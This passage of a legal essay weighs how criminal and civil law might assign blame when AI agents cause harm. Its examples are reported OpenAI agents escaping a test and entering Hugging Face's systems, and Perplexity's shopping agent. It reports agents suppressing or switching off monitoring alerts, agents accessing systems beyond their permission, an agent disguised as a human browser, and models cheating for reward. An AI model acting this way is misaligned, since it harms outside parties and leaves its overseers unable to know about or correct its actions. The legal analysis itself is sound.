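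LASST also relies on California's rule that a defendant may not argue that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". Even under that rule, LASST must still prove what OpenAI knew. The rule applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and Hugging Face is not the plaintiff here, so OpenAI may dispute whether it applies. It also governs only civil actions. In a prosecution, a company could still argue that no employee knew what its agents were doing, and if the jury believed this, it would usually have to acquit on any charge that required knowledge.

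### Whose login is it? *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Nobody had given OpenAI's agents permission to enter Hugging Face. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an AI agent that did have its user's permission, and the dispute is over whether that was enough. The agent is part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and can shop for the user. According to Baker McKenzie's summary of the allegations, it entered password-protected parts of Amazon's site through customers' accounts and disguised its activity as ordinary human browsing.

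Perplexity's agent needs Amazon's permission to use a customer's account if it acts as Perplexity, but not if it acts as the customer, since customers may log in to their own accounts. A federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction against the agent, finding that Amazon was likely to succeed under both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the state's computer fraud law. At that stage, the court rejected the argument that an agent necessarily has its user's authorization. The injunction is on hold pending an appeal, so the question is still open.

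The federal appeals court that covers California took a similar view of a human-run service in 2016, in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power had used its customers' Facebook logins, with their consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can turn him away even though the friend consented.

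Perplexity's best reply is that a browser is the customer's own tool, and that a shop cannot choose which browser its customers use. This is persuasive for a program that fills in a form while the customer watches, but less so if the company that supplies the program decides how it presents itself to the shop. The sensible answer may be to treat the purchase separately from how the program presents itself. When Comet buys a toaster that its user asked for, the purchase is the user's. If Amazon proves that the agent was disguised as a person, the disguise is Perplexity's act, because the user did not choose it and probably knew nothing about it.

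On that view, intent is present in this case because engineers design a disguise on purpose. The case could still affect criminal law, since the same statute governs prosecutions. Even a broad ruling for Amazon would probably not make most customers who use a forbidden shopping agent guilty of hacking, because prosecutors would have to prove that the customer intended the unauthorized access, and most customers would think they were just making a purchase.

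### Asking only what the humans knew

When an agent breaks into a system without being told to, the most cautious approach is to keep the existing rules and look for a guilty human. If an engineer saw that agents had escaped, understood what they might do and let them run, a prosecutor could charge him with an offense that requires recklessness. Official warnings make recklessness easier to prove. Baker McKenzie notes that the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners have urged organizations to limit what agents can access, log what they do and keep humans in charge of them. A manager who had read that guidance could not easily call the danger unimaginable.

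Under this approach, almost nobody would be guilty of hacking itself, because the offence requires intentional access. Being reckless about an agent's escape does not meet that requirement, and an engineer who should have checked the network but did not is even less culpable.

It also favours companies that monitor their agents badly, because their employees will not know what the agents did. American courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as a form of knowledge, but that doctrine covers a person who suspects a crime and avoids confirming it, not a company that spent too little on monitoring. OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Boone. Where an agent can do that, the humans may know very little about its most dangerous actions.

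OpenAI could say in July that it had not realized its agents would attack an outside company, but after more than 80 losses of control, a manager who ran the same test in the same way would find it hard to make that claim.

### Reading culpability from the system

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose letting courts use an AI's observable characteristics as evidence about the people behind it. The AI's goal-directedness would stand in for intent, its capacity to predict results for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. The court would then draw a causal graph linking developers, the firms that adapt the model, deployers, users and the AI systems themselves, and use it to divide the blame.

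In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request was lawful and general, so it does not prove that the user had specific knowledge of the copying. The developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool. Both the user and the developer can point to the agent's independence.

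Applied to Hugging Face, the method would record hundreds of agents pursuing one aim for two and a half days, in an environment with a flaw and, if California is right, with their usual protections removed. The environment and any removal of protections are good evidence against OpenAI because people chose them. The agents' persistence shows how capable they were, not what OpenAI intended, and a court that treated it as a proxy for intent would be convicting the company of something its staff did not want. That approach would also make a developer guiltier the better its model was at planning, even if the developer had been careful.

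Mukherjee and Chang can answer that their method is a tool for finding evidence, not a rule for convicting, and that an AI's apparent aims come from training that people designed. This is a good answer when there is evidence of what the training rewarded. If a company had rewarded its models for high scores however they got them, and had seen them cheat, their later cheating would be some evidence about the company. The method is also meant to protect defendants, so a firm with strong safeguards could use them to show that it was not to blame. The method could work well in civil cases, where a jury weighs probabilities. A criminal court should accept it only as a way of finding out what particular people knew.

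### Attributing the machine's purpose to people

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, not a description of a person's mental state. A court held a man to the sale of his farm, though he claimed he had signed as a joke, because the buyer reasonably took him seriously. Automated contracts likewise bind people who never reviewed them, and courts convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would therefore ask when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and then attribute that conduct to a human or corporate principal.

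They support this with two experiments on AI agents, which tested whether the agents kept pursuing a goal after repeated failures and whether they devised negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. They state that none of this requires an AI to be conscious or to have rights.

The approach explains contract law well. It would also cover a company whose AI sends investors false messages that no employee reads, because a court could treat the deception as purposeful and attribute it to the company.

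But contract law binds people to protect those who relied on them, whereas a conviction condemns the defendant. Gervais and Nay themselves cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952), in which a scrap collector took spent bomb casings from an Air Force range, believing they were abandoned. He meant to take them, and anyone watching would have seen a purposeful act. The Supreme Court still overturned his conviction for theft because the jury did not have to decide whether he meant to take someone else's property. It is hard to see why a machine's visible purpose should be enough to convict its owner when the man's own was not enough to convict him.

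Corporate criminal liability does not fill this gap either. An American company is criminally liable when an employee commits a crime in the course of the job, or when courts combine what several employees knew. In both cases the knowledge comes from humans. A legislature could extend the rule to software, but that would be new law, and it would probably be better to limit it to fines on companies.

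### Offenses that need no intent

A legislature could also avoid the question of intent by punishing the dangerous conduct itself. Drunk driving is a crime whether or not the driver hits anyone or means any harm. English courts have long convicted companies for letting pollution into rivers, without requiring proof that they intended it or were careless. The equivalent for AI might be an offence of running a model with advanced hacking ability, without specified controls, in an environment that can reach the internet. Gervais and Nay also see a place for endangerment offences, alongside recklessness, in dealing with AI.

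Such a law would fit both sets of incidents. The question would be whether the company had isolated the test, and the company would have the records to answer it. A prosecutor would not have to show what the agents were trying to do, whether anyone at OpenAI had read a warning, or whether Claude "believed" it was in a simulation.

The main objection is that criminal law should not punish people who did nothing blameworthy. A small security firm might follow every published practice and still lose control of an agent through a flaw that nobody had discovered. Fear of prosecution could also deter the testing that reveals dangerous abilities before criminals exploit them. Both concerns are serious if the crime is letting an agent escape, but much less so if the crime is omitting a listed precaution and anyone who took reasonable care has a defense. A company can control which precautions it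 takes, even if an agent then escapes.

A duty to report each loss of control would be even easier to enforce. It would apply after the event, when humans know what has happened, so a prosecutor could prove knowledge in the ordinary way. If California's figures are right, OpenAI knew of more than 80 incidents and had told the public about 27.
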